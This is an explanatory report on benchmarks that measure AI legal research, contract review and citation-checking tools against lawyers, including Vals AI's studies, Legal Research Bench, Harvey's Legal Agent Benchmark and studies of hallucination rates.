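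It tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools from smaller companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four answered in July 2025 from a single prompt, with no follow-up questions. Lawyers supplied by an American law firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them, with at least two graders for each answer.

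Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness for 40% and appropriateness for 10%. Authoritativeness depended on whether an answer cited relevant sources that were still good law. Appropriateness depended on whether a lawyer could pass the answer to a colleague or client without changes.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products all scored close to 80%, and LawNext reported 71% for the lawyers. The legal tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT but cited better sources, averaging 76% for authoritativeness against ChatGPT's 70%. Vals AI attributes the difference to the legal tools' access to their own legal databases.

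The graders gave each answer 0 to 3 marks for accuracy, so 80% accuracy means an average of 2.4 marks, not necessarily one wrong answer in five. One product could reach 80% with full marks on 80% of questions and zero on the rest, which would mean that one answer in five was flatly wrong or missing. Another could reach it with full marks on 40% of questions and two marks on the other 60%, which would mean that most answers had small flaws but all reached the right conclusion. A lawyer with a lot at stake would much prefer the second product, but both would have the same average score.

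The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks mainly because their short answers left out parts of the model answer. Some of the AI products' zeros could not have misled anyone, because Counsel Stack failed to respond to four questions and Midpage to three. The published report doesn't give the number of substantively wrong answers, which matters more than the average score for high-stakes work.

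Two of the sample questions show the difference. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the basic rule from the statute and one court ruling but did not analyse the exceptions, and scored 18%. Every AI product explained the exceptions and scored at least 80%. Another question was about an investor's rights under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products either mistook it for a real estate question or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

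The AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. When the lawyers scored higher, the average gap was 9 points.

The test made research easier than it usually is. Each question specified where to look, such as California primary law, which removed the risk of a tool searching the wrong jurisdiction. Only 14 questions covered more than one jurisdiction, and scores on those were 14 points lower on average. The lawyers may also have been a weak baseline. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that they don't seem to have had a strong incentive to keep digging, and that they had no partner sending unsatisfactory work back. Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals AI, told the site that the study had not tested research for court filings, "which is really where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots.

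The largest providers were missing from the Vals AI benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, LawNext reported, and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, agreed to take part and then withdrew. vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer suspects that big brands have more to lose from coming second, even by 1%. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before publication, so the scores come only from companies willing to have them published. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

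Thomson Reuters wrote in 2024 that it wanted to help build shared benchmarks for legal AI. Its CoCounsel assistant took part in an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks, in February 2025, but LexisNexis withdrew from it, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

### How 20% of answers and 2% of claims can both be wrong

Vals AI's graders marked each answer as a whole. Researchers can also break an answer into single claims and check each one against the evidence. They can then calculate both the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim (the answer-level rate) and the share of all claims that are unsupported (the claim-level rate). The two rates can differ widely.

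Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report both in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested eight laboratory-built retrieval systems, which combined two search methods with four language models. The test had 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The best system overall used GPT-5 with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. The worst used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and nearly half of its answers contained an unsupported claim.

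The table gives the results for the best system. Its last two rows come from 142 additional questions that an outside legal expert wrote to check the findings.

| Questions | Claims per answer | Answers with an unsupported claim | Claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, benchmark (149) | 17.9 | 20.1% | 1.5% |
| Civil code, benchmark (168) | 7.5 | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| GDPR, expert-written (71) | 5.2 | 22.5% | 7.2% |
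| Civil code, expert-written (71) | 4.9 | 33.8% | 11.8% |

The two rates in the first row differ so much because each answer contains many claims. On the 149 GDPR questions, the system wrote about 2,670 claims, of which 51 (1.9%) were unsupported. Those 51 claims appeared in 30 answers, or 20% of the answers. The study reports 1.5% rather than 1.9%, apparently because it calculates the share for each answer and then averages the shares. Half of the 30 flawed answers contained one unsupported claim, and one contained five.

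The gap between the share of claims that are bad and the share of answers containing a bad claim widens as answers get longer. If 2% of claims are bad and the errors fall at random, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and an answer with 18 claims has about a 30% chance. The real figure for the GDPR was lower than this calculation gives because some answers contained several errors.

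Lawyers need both the answer-level and the claim-level error rates. The answer-level rate matters if someone sends the answer to a client as it stands, because one wrong claim can be enough to spoil the advice. The claim-level rate shows how much sound text a checker must read to find the errors, which here was about 50 supported claims for each unsupported one. A vendor can therefore advertise 98% accuracy for the same product that a critic says gives a flawed answer one time in five.

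The "under 2%" figure looks unreliable given the results on the expert-written questions, where the same system had unsupported claims in a third of its civil-code answers and was no longer the best. GPT-4 paired with E5, a search method that matches meaning as well as words, had an unsupported claim in 4.2% of its GDPR answers and 8.5% of its civil-code answers. Das and colleagues say that the main trends carried over. The Llama systems were again weak, but the ranking at the top changed. Questions with false premises were also harder in this set. GPT-5 with BM25 had an unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to those about the GDPR, but in none of its answers to the benchmark's eight false-premise questions.

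An unsupported claim may be true but absent from the evidence, so the study also reports a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This should never exceed the ordinary rate, which counts all unsupported claims, but for the best system on the civil code the stricter rate is 16.6% of answers and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The two rates presumably come from different checking methods. If so, the choice of checker can change a result as much as the choice of model does.

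None of the eight systems is a commercial product, and the newest model among them dates from 2025. They also search only once per question, unlike agents. The study is more useful for learning how to count errors than for estimating how many a lawyer will encounter in a paid service today.

### Invented citations fell, then rose

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whose citation-checking agent was described earlier, also ran a much narrower test that looked only at case citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI fabrications. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

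In the experiment, a citation counted as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the latest model tested. The difference between those two models is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's error rate and about a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

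The newer models also put more citations in each document, so even a constant error rate would leave more bad ones to find. They cited less famous cases too. Later courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. A judge or opposing lawyer will probably recognise a landmark case and notice a mistake about it, but will have to look up an obscure one.

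These rates are a lower limit on citation errors because they exclude real cases cited for points those cases don't support. They also come from tests of one particular use, asking a free chatbot to write a legal document. Many self-represented litigants do this, but a firm with a Westlaw subscription is not supposed to work that way.

The experiment shows that a newer model won't necessarily hallucinate less. It doesn't show whether the rise continued, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times. The best GPT-6.2 models make only 0.03 material hallucinations per task on a benchmark of client work run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but those tasks come with their own documents and don't require the model to find the law.

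### Legal Research Bench, 2026

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test and is more demanding than the tests above. It tested 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, on 413 open-ended questions about US law. The researchers work at Vals AI, the company behind the 2025 comparison with lawyers.

Fifteen practising attorneys, with 15 years' experience on average, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and has a reference answer and a list of the things a correct answer must contain, nine on average. The models worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, read pages, and spend up to three hours on each question.

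The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion. An answer also fails if any citation has a dead link or leads to something other than the authority claimed.

One of the public sample questions concerns a Virginia company that leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The client has stopped paying the finance company and asks whether this is allowed and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answer to both is generally no, because Virginia's commercial code makes a business's promise to pay under this kind of lease irrevocable once it has accepted the goods.

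This question has 12 grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, cited eight genuine authorities but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, met all 12 but failed because it cited nothing. A supervising lawyer would probably have found both answers useful, but could not have relied on either without more work.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass rate, 42.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 40.0%. The lowest rate was 12.6%. With partial credit for each criterion met, the same models scored between 68% and 86%. The arithmetic is similar to that of the Luxembourg study, because an answer with nine requirements fails if it misses any one of them.

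But many of the failures were serious. On average across the models, answers to 29.5% of questions missed at least one of the most important criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. These misses accounted for about 41% of all failures. In another 4.3% of cases, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of a bad citation. By this measure, omissions and wrong conclusions are now a much bigger problem than bad citations, roughly the opposite of what newspaper stories about lawyers citing fake cases would suggest.

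The average all-pass rate was 44.2% for health law but 14.9% for family law, where a mistake might affect custody of a child. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting decisions, had a rate of 20.4%, against 29.9% for the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, even though the tools had no commercial citator. Without search or any other tool, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, so most of its success depended on finding and reading sources.

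Vals AI has kept testing new models. The live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), gave these scores on November 5, 2026:

| Model | Fully correct answers | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
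| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | $23.61 | 112 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |

The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. Its scores are consistent with a test on Vals AI's 208 secret questions, since 55.8% is 116 out of 208 and 55.3% is 115. Only one question therefore separates first place from fourth, and each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 12-point rise since Opus 4.8 took only a few months and is more than noise. Even so, the best model on the list gave an incomplete, wrong or badly sourced answer to 44% of the questions.

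The 44% is not comparable with the 17% and 33% from 2024, so it does not show that the tools have become worse. Magesh and colleagues accepted true but partial answers, which Legal Research Bench fails. The questions, graders and systems were also different.

Another AI model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers, which seems to be a minor weakness. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade a sample of 45 answers. GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorney majority's 86.7% of the time, and the attorneys matched one another 87.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter than the attorneys.

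A bigger weakness is that no lawyers took the test, so nobody knows how an associate would score. The lawyers in the 2025 comparison lost marks for the sort of omission that scores zero on this test, so an associate with half an hour might well do worse than 55.8%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that agents "remain far from reliable", and they are right as far as filing an answer unread is concerned. The results are a strong reason to check the output, but until lawyers take the test, they are almost no evidence of whether a lawyer working alone would have done better.

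It also tests models with free sources inside Vals AI's own software, which lawyers do not buy. A commercial product adds a licensed database and a citator, which should help, but it may also use a cheaper model or give it less time. None of these studies tested the 2026 versions of Westlaw's, LexisNexis's or vLex's research tools. The only independent error rates they give for the products most lawyers use are from 2024.

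### A result that would settle it

The most useful study would test the current versions of those products and the leading chatbots on a random sample of real questions from lawyers. Only the companies have records of those questions. Thomson Reuters would have a reason to share a sample, with client details removed, because it complained that the questions in the 2024 audit were unrepresentative. Lawyers would answer the same questions under normal conditions, with a supervisor and a deadline. Graders who did not know the source of each answer would separately record invented authorities, citations that do not support the claim, and omitted controlling law, and would note whether each error changed the advice. Companies would have to agree beforehand not to withdraw.

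The most useful measure would be the share of answers with an error serious enough to change the advice. If a tool's share were no higher than the lawyers', the people who want to compare tools with lawyers would be right about that kind of research. If it were clearly higher, the sceptics would be right, whatever the average scores. The result could also vary by area of law, with tools matching lawyers on health regulation but doing much worse on family law. The figures from Legal Research Bench make this the most likely outcome, and lawyers would then know where to focus their checking.

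A study like this is affordable. To tell a 5% rate of serious errors from a 10% rate by the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 430 answers from each side. Legal Research Bench already has 413 questions, which took roughly 1,650 hours of attorney time to write. A cheaper first step would be to have practising lawyers answer them. The lawyers in the 2025 comparison took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawNext. At that pace, one full set of answers would take about 160 hours, though these questions are harder and may take longer.

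Researchers would also need to repeat the study whenever a company changed the model inside its product. On the Legal Research Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%, and GPT-6 Sol, its successor in name, scored 28.9%. The newer model cost less than a quarter as much per question and took a third of the time, which may explain its lower score.

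## How well the tools handle contracts and transactions

Most of what matters in a business deal is in the parties' own documents, so a tool that reviews them rarely has to research the law. It must read everything, notice when two documents disagree, and turn its findings into a memo or a marked-up contract. By late 2026 the best models met about 95% of the individual requirements that lawyers had set for such work, but they met every requirement in at most about a quarter of the tasks.

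### What a transaction asks of a reviewer

Before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers carry out due diligence to find out what the buyer would be taking on. The seller opens a data room, an online store of documents such as contracts, accounts, permits and employment agreements. According to *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026), the seller's folders are often a poor guide to their contents, so lawyers may have to open a document just to learn what it is and which specialist should read it.

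The lawyers look mainly for terms that change the deal. A change-of-control clause, for example, gives the other party to a contract some right, such as the right to cancel, if the company is sold. Someone buying a software company for its three largest customers needs to know before signing whether any of them could leave because of the sale. The clause may not contain the words "change of control", and it may be in a section on assignment (transferring the contract to someone else) or in an amendment signed years later.

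Lawyers also negotiate contracts by exchanging redlines, copies that show each side's insertions and deletions. *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a services agreement that, after earlier rounds of negotiation, the other side returns with higher credits for poor service, a 50% fee for early termination, a new governing law and other changes. The reviewer has the earlier versions, emails recording past concessions, and the client's playbook, which sets out the positions the client will accept. Some changes only record what both sides have agreed, so the reviewer should accept them. Others call for a counter-offer or a refusal. The reviewer must refer the choice of governing law to someone with more authority, and a tool that settles it alone has made a serious mistake even if it negotiates every other point well.

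The documents must also agree with each other. If a company's records show an investor holding 200,000 shares, there should be a signed agreement, a board approval and a payment to match.

### Seven tasks in February 2025

The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, was an early comparison of AI products with lawyers on this kind of work. Eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied the questions, documents and reference answers. The products were CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant (from Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to large law firms) and Oliver (from Vecflow, a smaller start-up). An outside company found independent lawyers of average ability to do the same work without AI. The lawyers had two weeks and believed it was an ordinary client job. An AI model then graded every answer against a list of checks.

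The table gives the scores as percentages. A dash means that the maker did not enter its product for the task or withdrew it.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey Assistant | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
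| Redlining | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 59.4 or 65.0 | – |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 78.0 | – | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| Searching US company filings | 70.1 | – | – | – | 55.2 |

The report gives Harvey Assistant two scores for redlining, 65.0% in its summary table and 59.4% in its discussion. The lower score is probably right, because it equals 41 of the task's 69 checks, while no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

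Harvey Assistant's four-point lead over the lawyers on extraction is within the margin of error. The tools' leads on summaries and questions are mostly too large for chance to explain, and so is the lawyers' lead on redlining. In one redlining question, the lawyers easily found the single paragraph that the other side had added to a licence agreement. Harvey Assistant found it too but also reported many changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI could not tell the new text from the old. However, Vals AI tested both products' general assistants, not the features their makers had built for redlining.

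In the extraction task, the tools made the kind of error that matters most in due diligence, which is leaving things out. One question asked for every passage disclaiming warranties in a contract that had three. Each tool found at least one, but none found all three. The hardest question asked for 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right, Harvey Assistant 36.7% and the lawyers 39.2%, so careful reading by a person didn't guarantee accuracy either.

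The lawyers lost many of their marks because their answers were brief. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that the party in breach sometimes had time to fix the problem first. Every tool mentioned this. A client would want to know it, but nobody had told the lawyers how detailed an answer the graders expected.

These scores are for product versions that are now almost two years old. LexisNexis said it withdrew because an upgrade had already made the results inaccurate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*.

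### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

In May 2026 Harvey released a much harder test, which asks for finished work instead of answers to questions. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts, about 60 per task. Harvey's team began with real client matters, split them into the jobs a partner would give an associate, and generated scenarios and documents for them.

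Each task gives an agent a short instruction, about 50 words on average, and a folder of files for one client. The agent has to work out which files matter and produce a memo, contract or other document. Harvey has since added tasks without a ready-made folder. In these, according to *Recursa* (2026), the agent must search all 9,288 files of a fictional law firm with 46 clients.

One of the original tasks concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. A partner asks the agent to find the change-of-control provisions in the data room, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The data room holds eight important contracts, along with an annual report, a deferred pay plan and other files that may or may not matter.

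These documents contain nine planted legal issues, each covered by four to nine criteria, for a total of 57. The criteria test whether the memo gets the facts right, rates the severity correctly, works out the money at stake and recommends the right action. Some are simple, such as one that requires the agent to notice that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive once the company changes hands. Others require the agent to combine information from several contracts by adding up the total exposure, setting out a timeline for getting everyone's consent, and reconciling different definitions of "change of control". One contract might count any sale of more than half the shares, while another counts only a merger.

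An agent completes the task only if its memo meets all 57 criteria, and Harvey gives "no partial credit for catching most of the issues". Grupen and colleagues argue that a missed issue could change the price, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or come to light after the buyer has paid. A memo that covers eight other issues well looks finished until someone finds the missed one.

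Harvey sells legal AI, and LawNext pointed out at the launch that Harvey's team and research partners chose what counts as good legal work. The scores that followed were low, but Harvey's researchers concluded from them that no single model is enough and that law firms will need several. That conclusion suits Harvey, which sells a product that offers models from more than one company.

### The scores so far

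*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first results three weeks after the launch, using a private set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. Agents that checked their draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, a sizeable difference when the best score was 7.1%.

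Two testing companies now run public leaderboards on 120 private tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) on November 19, 2026, completing 27.1% of tasks. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%. The table shows the leaders and some models that appear on both leaderboards. A dash means the leaderboard's main list or summary has no figure.

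| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Criteria met, Vals AI | Tasks completed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% | – | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% | 13.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% | 9.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% | 15.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | – | 7.2% | 91.0% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | – | – | 20.8% | 94.4% |

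With 120 tasks, a score near 27% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the order of the top models on either board means little. Mergers and acquisitions is one of the models' better areas by share of criteria met, with the five best models on the Vals AI board meeting between 97.3% and 97.9%.

### Why the boards disagree

Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, completed 23.3% of tasks on one board and 13.1% on the other, although it met about the same share of criteria on both. Much of the gap probably arises because only Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Muse Wonder Full averaged 0.62 of these per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 and scored nearly the same on both boards. Another Meta model,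 Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and completed 8.9% of tasks.

The boards also use different software and graders. Vals AI runs the agents in Harvey's own software, with some fixes, and averages the verdicts of two AI judges. Artificial Analysis launched its version in July using its own software, without Harvey's tools for producing Word and PowerPoint files (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). It had a single AI judge at launch and now uses three. Both companies warn readers not to compare their current scores with those from earlier versions.

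Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored very differently on task completion depending on the set-up. Its commonly quoted scores come from Harvey's evaluation on the private tasks, where it met 94.1% of the criteria and completed 11.7% of the tasks, according to Anthropic's system card. Harvey (2026) also reports the 11.7%. When Anthropic ran 1,235 of the public tasks itself, with a different set of tools, the model met 93.7% of the criteria and completed 23.6% of the tasks. It scored 17.8% on a third leaderboard, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, which uses the public tasks.

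The public tasks may be easier, or models may have trained on them or similar ones, since anyone can download them. Whatever the reason, the share of tasks completed doubled while the share of criteria met hardly changed. A law firm that picks a model only by the share of tasks completed could mistake a difference in test set-ups for a difference between models.

### What 94% of the criteria amounts to

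If each of the 57 criteria in the Crestview task had a 94.1% chance of being met, independently of the rest, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 3% (0.941^57). Claude Opus 5 completed 11.7% of the private tasks, nearly four times that rate, so its misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

Some of the clustering comes from differences between tasks. The public tasks have between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56. On the same assumption, an agent would complete a task with 23 criteria about 25% of the time. Criteria for the same issue also tend to fail together, because an agent that never opens the relevant contract fails all of them.

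But the missed criteria don't cluster very much. If the criteria for each issue always passed or failed together, the Crestview task would amount to nine independent tests, and the chance of passing all nine would be 0.941 to the ninth power, or 58%. The actual figure is much closer to the 3% expected if every criterion were independent. On tasks of this size, a model that meets 94.1% of the criteria misses 3.4 on average. About 12% of its memos miss none, so the failed memos miss about 3.8 each. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the typical failed memo has a few scattered mistakes, and that fewer memos miss one entire issue and get everything else right.

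A model whose misses were independent of one another would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria to complete 90% of such tasks. It could miss only about one criterion in 540, while Claude Opus 5 missed one in 17. If the misses clustered completely by issue, the model would have to meet 98.8%. Small gains near the top therefore greatly increase the share of tasks completed. On the Vals AI board, Gemini 4 Argon met only 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra, but completed 27.1% of the tasks, compared with 16.3%.

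### Whether all-pass grading is fair

Harvey's argument for all-pass grading fits a memo that goes straight to the client, but the Crestview task asks for a draft ready for review, and partners expect to correct an associate's draft. A memo that overlooks the largest contract fails, but so does one that finds all nine issues and rates one of them as medium risk instead of high. The criteria also cover formatting choices. All-pass grading is a good test of whether a lawyer could safely skip the review, which they clearly could not, but a poor measure of how much the draft would help a lawyer who does review it. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which counts work that misses no more than one or two criteria, and a supervising partner would probably find that more useful.

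The standard also means that small faults in the test can greatly affect the scores. In the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because nobody could have met them. If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones, that is roughly one criterion in 400. But if each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, would have been impossible to complete.

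Mistakes by the graders have the same effect. A grader that wrongly fails just 1% of criteria would fail a flawless 57-criterion memo 44% of the time. Expert graders disagree far more often than that, and the attorneys who graded legal research answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed with their own majority on only 83.4% of criteria. Some of the gap between 27% and 100% may therefore be impossible to close, however good the memos are.

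*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, found that few benchmarks test their AI graders thoroughly against human graders. Several report only that AI graders agree with each other. Artificial Analysis similarly checked its single AI grader in July against a panel that apparently consisted of other models.

The biggest gap is that lawyers seem not to have taken the test. Harvey's posts and the three leaderboards report no score for a lawyer. The closest human baseline is in the Vals AI report of February 2025, where the lawyers' highest average on any task was 80.2%. A lawyer with an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion would complete a 57-criterion task about three times in a million. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different and the lawyers didn't know that completeness would count for so much, but it makes it hard to treat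 27% as evidence that the models are worse than associates. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites a 2024 study by the same team in which language models matched or beat junior lawyers and outsourcing firms at contract review, though on much simpler tasks.

It would be useful to run a small trial in which associates did 30 of the tasks, partners corrected their drafts, and graders scored the drafts before and after correction. Thirty tasks are enough to tell a 20% completion rate from a 60% one. If most of the corrected drafts also failed, the grading standard would be stricter than the one law firms apply to their own work.

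### Checking who owns a start-up

Checks of ownership records are easier to grade than memos because lawyers can agree on the right answers. Before an investor puts money into a start-up, lawyers trace every entry in its capitalisation table back to the supporting documents. The table is a spreadsheet that lists who holds the company's shares, options and other securities.

Suppose a company grants an employee 1,000 share options. A ten-for-one share split later turns them into 10,000. The employee uses 4,000 of them to buy shares, and the rest expire. The company's capitalization table should now show 4,000 shares and no options for that employee, but no single document gives that answer. A reviewer who misses the split will get it wrong by a factor of ten. If a tool handles each document correctly 95% of the time, it will get a chain of five right only about 77% of the time.

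Colombo, Boudiaf and colleagues (2025), in *Does It Tie Out?*, tested AI on the data rooms of four real start-ups. Experienced legal professionals had marked the true discrepancies between the tables and the documents. A tool got credit only if it identified the right kind of discrepancy and the right supporting evidence. The researchers scored the results by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. (The email example earlier, with 80% recall and 67% precision, has an F1 of 73%.)

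An agent built on GPT-5.1, which searched the data room again for each check, scored 29% overall. Its score fell from 55% on the smallest data room to 28% on the largest. The researchers' own system scored 85%. It first reads all the documents and builds a timeline of every grant, transfer and amendment, then runs its checks on the timeline.

The agent did reasonably well when the table and a document gave different numbers. It did badly when something was missing, such as a board approval that nobody had ever signed. To report a missing document, a tool has to establish that it appears nowhere in thousands of pages, but a failed search can mean either that the document is absent or that the search was poor. Missing information and approvals were among the most common problems in the data rooms of the more mature companies.

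The researchers work for Equall, which sells the winning system, and they also built the system it beat. The sample of four companies is small, and current agents would probably score well above 29%. Proving that something is missing will probably still be difficult after that score is out of date.

### Leaving the judgment to lawyers

Models also leave out points when they have the whole text. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave them single clauses from Japanese model contracts and measured how many points they raised from the official commentary, which a committee supervised by lawyers wrote. Anthropic's Opus raised 47.5% of the points, and every open model tested raised between 17% and 27%. The test has no lawyer's score for comparison, and a good reviewer might leave out minor points on purpose. Even so, these rates are far below the 95% on Harvey's benchmark, where agents spend many minutes looking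 for planted issues.

Hübers and colleagues describe LEXI, a system that leaves the legal judgments to lawyers. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, built it with the law firm GÖRG for company purchases. LEXI first sorts each document in the data room into one of 72 types, and lawyers can correct the result. The type determines a list of questions about the document, such as which country's law governs it. For each question, the model gives an answer, the passage it relied on and the page number, or indicates that it found nothing. The software then searches the document for the passage and highlights it only if it is there.

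Lawyers review the answers, add recommendations and rate each risk. LEXI drafts the report only from reviewed answers, and its instructions forbid the model to change a lawyer's risk rating. The lawyers edit the draft before it goes to the client.

The evidence that the tool works is still thin. On two small data rooms, with 76 and 73 documents, the best version ranked the correct document type first for 98.1% and 95.2% of documents. A human expert checked 41 extracted answers and found them all correct, but a tool that gets 7% of its answers wrong would still get all 41 right about one time in 20. Hübers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small and have not yet formally tested the report stage.

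The design protects lawyers well against false answers, because each answer comes with a passage to check, but less well against omissions. If LEXI gives a document the wrong type and the lawyer doesn't notice, the model answers the wrong list of questions. A risk that no question covers will not come up. And if the model's output is "nothing found", the lawyer has no passage to check.

Lawyers can check those "nothing found" answers by sampling, as they do in technology-assisted review. Suppose a tool reports that 270 of a company's 300 contracts have no change-of-control clause, and a lawyer reads 60 of the 270 at random and finds no such clause. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 11 of the 270 could still have one. That might be good enough for disclosure in a lawsuit. But if a client is buying the company, one of the 11 could be the contract with its largest customer, so the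 lawyer would do better to read the most valuable contracts in full, whatever the tool reports, and sample the rest.

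## Whether checking catches the errors

Lawyers can use a tool that makes mistakes if someone finds the mistakes before a court or client acts on them. Researchers have tested checking software much more thoroughly than they have tested lawyers' checking. The best software finds nearly every invented case but misses many subtler errors and raises a lot of false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI errors practising lawyers catch.

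### A benchmark of planted errors

Liu and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's rate of invented citations had risen again, also tested whether AI can catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They treated the original citations as correct because briefs from those years are unlikely to contain AI-written text and lawyers tend to prepare appeals carefully.

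They made five kinds of change. They replaced some references with ones that don't exist and gave others the name of a different real case. They moved pincites to an earlier page of the same opinion. They swapped a word or two in quotations for synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". They also altered the holdings attributed to cases. In one excerpt, they changed the authority under which members of the US Parole Commission act from a statute to the Eighth Amendment.

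Liu and colleagues added 300 short statements of holdings, written by older language models, to the benchmark. Only 42 were right when checked against Westlaw. The full benchmark has 1,300 entries and 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. The researchers kept 390 entries for the final test.

### How an agent checks one excerpt

The checking agent can take eight kinds of action, such as looking up a citation in the free database CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web. It can take at most 30 steps per excerpt. In its notes, it lists every citation, quotation and legal proposition in the excerpt and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending.

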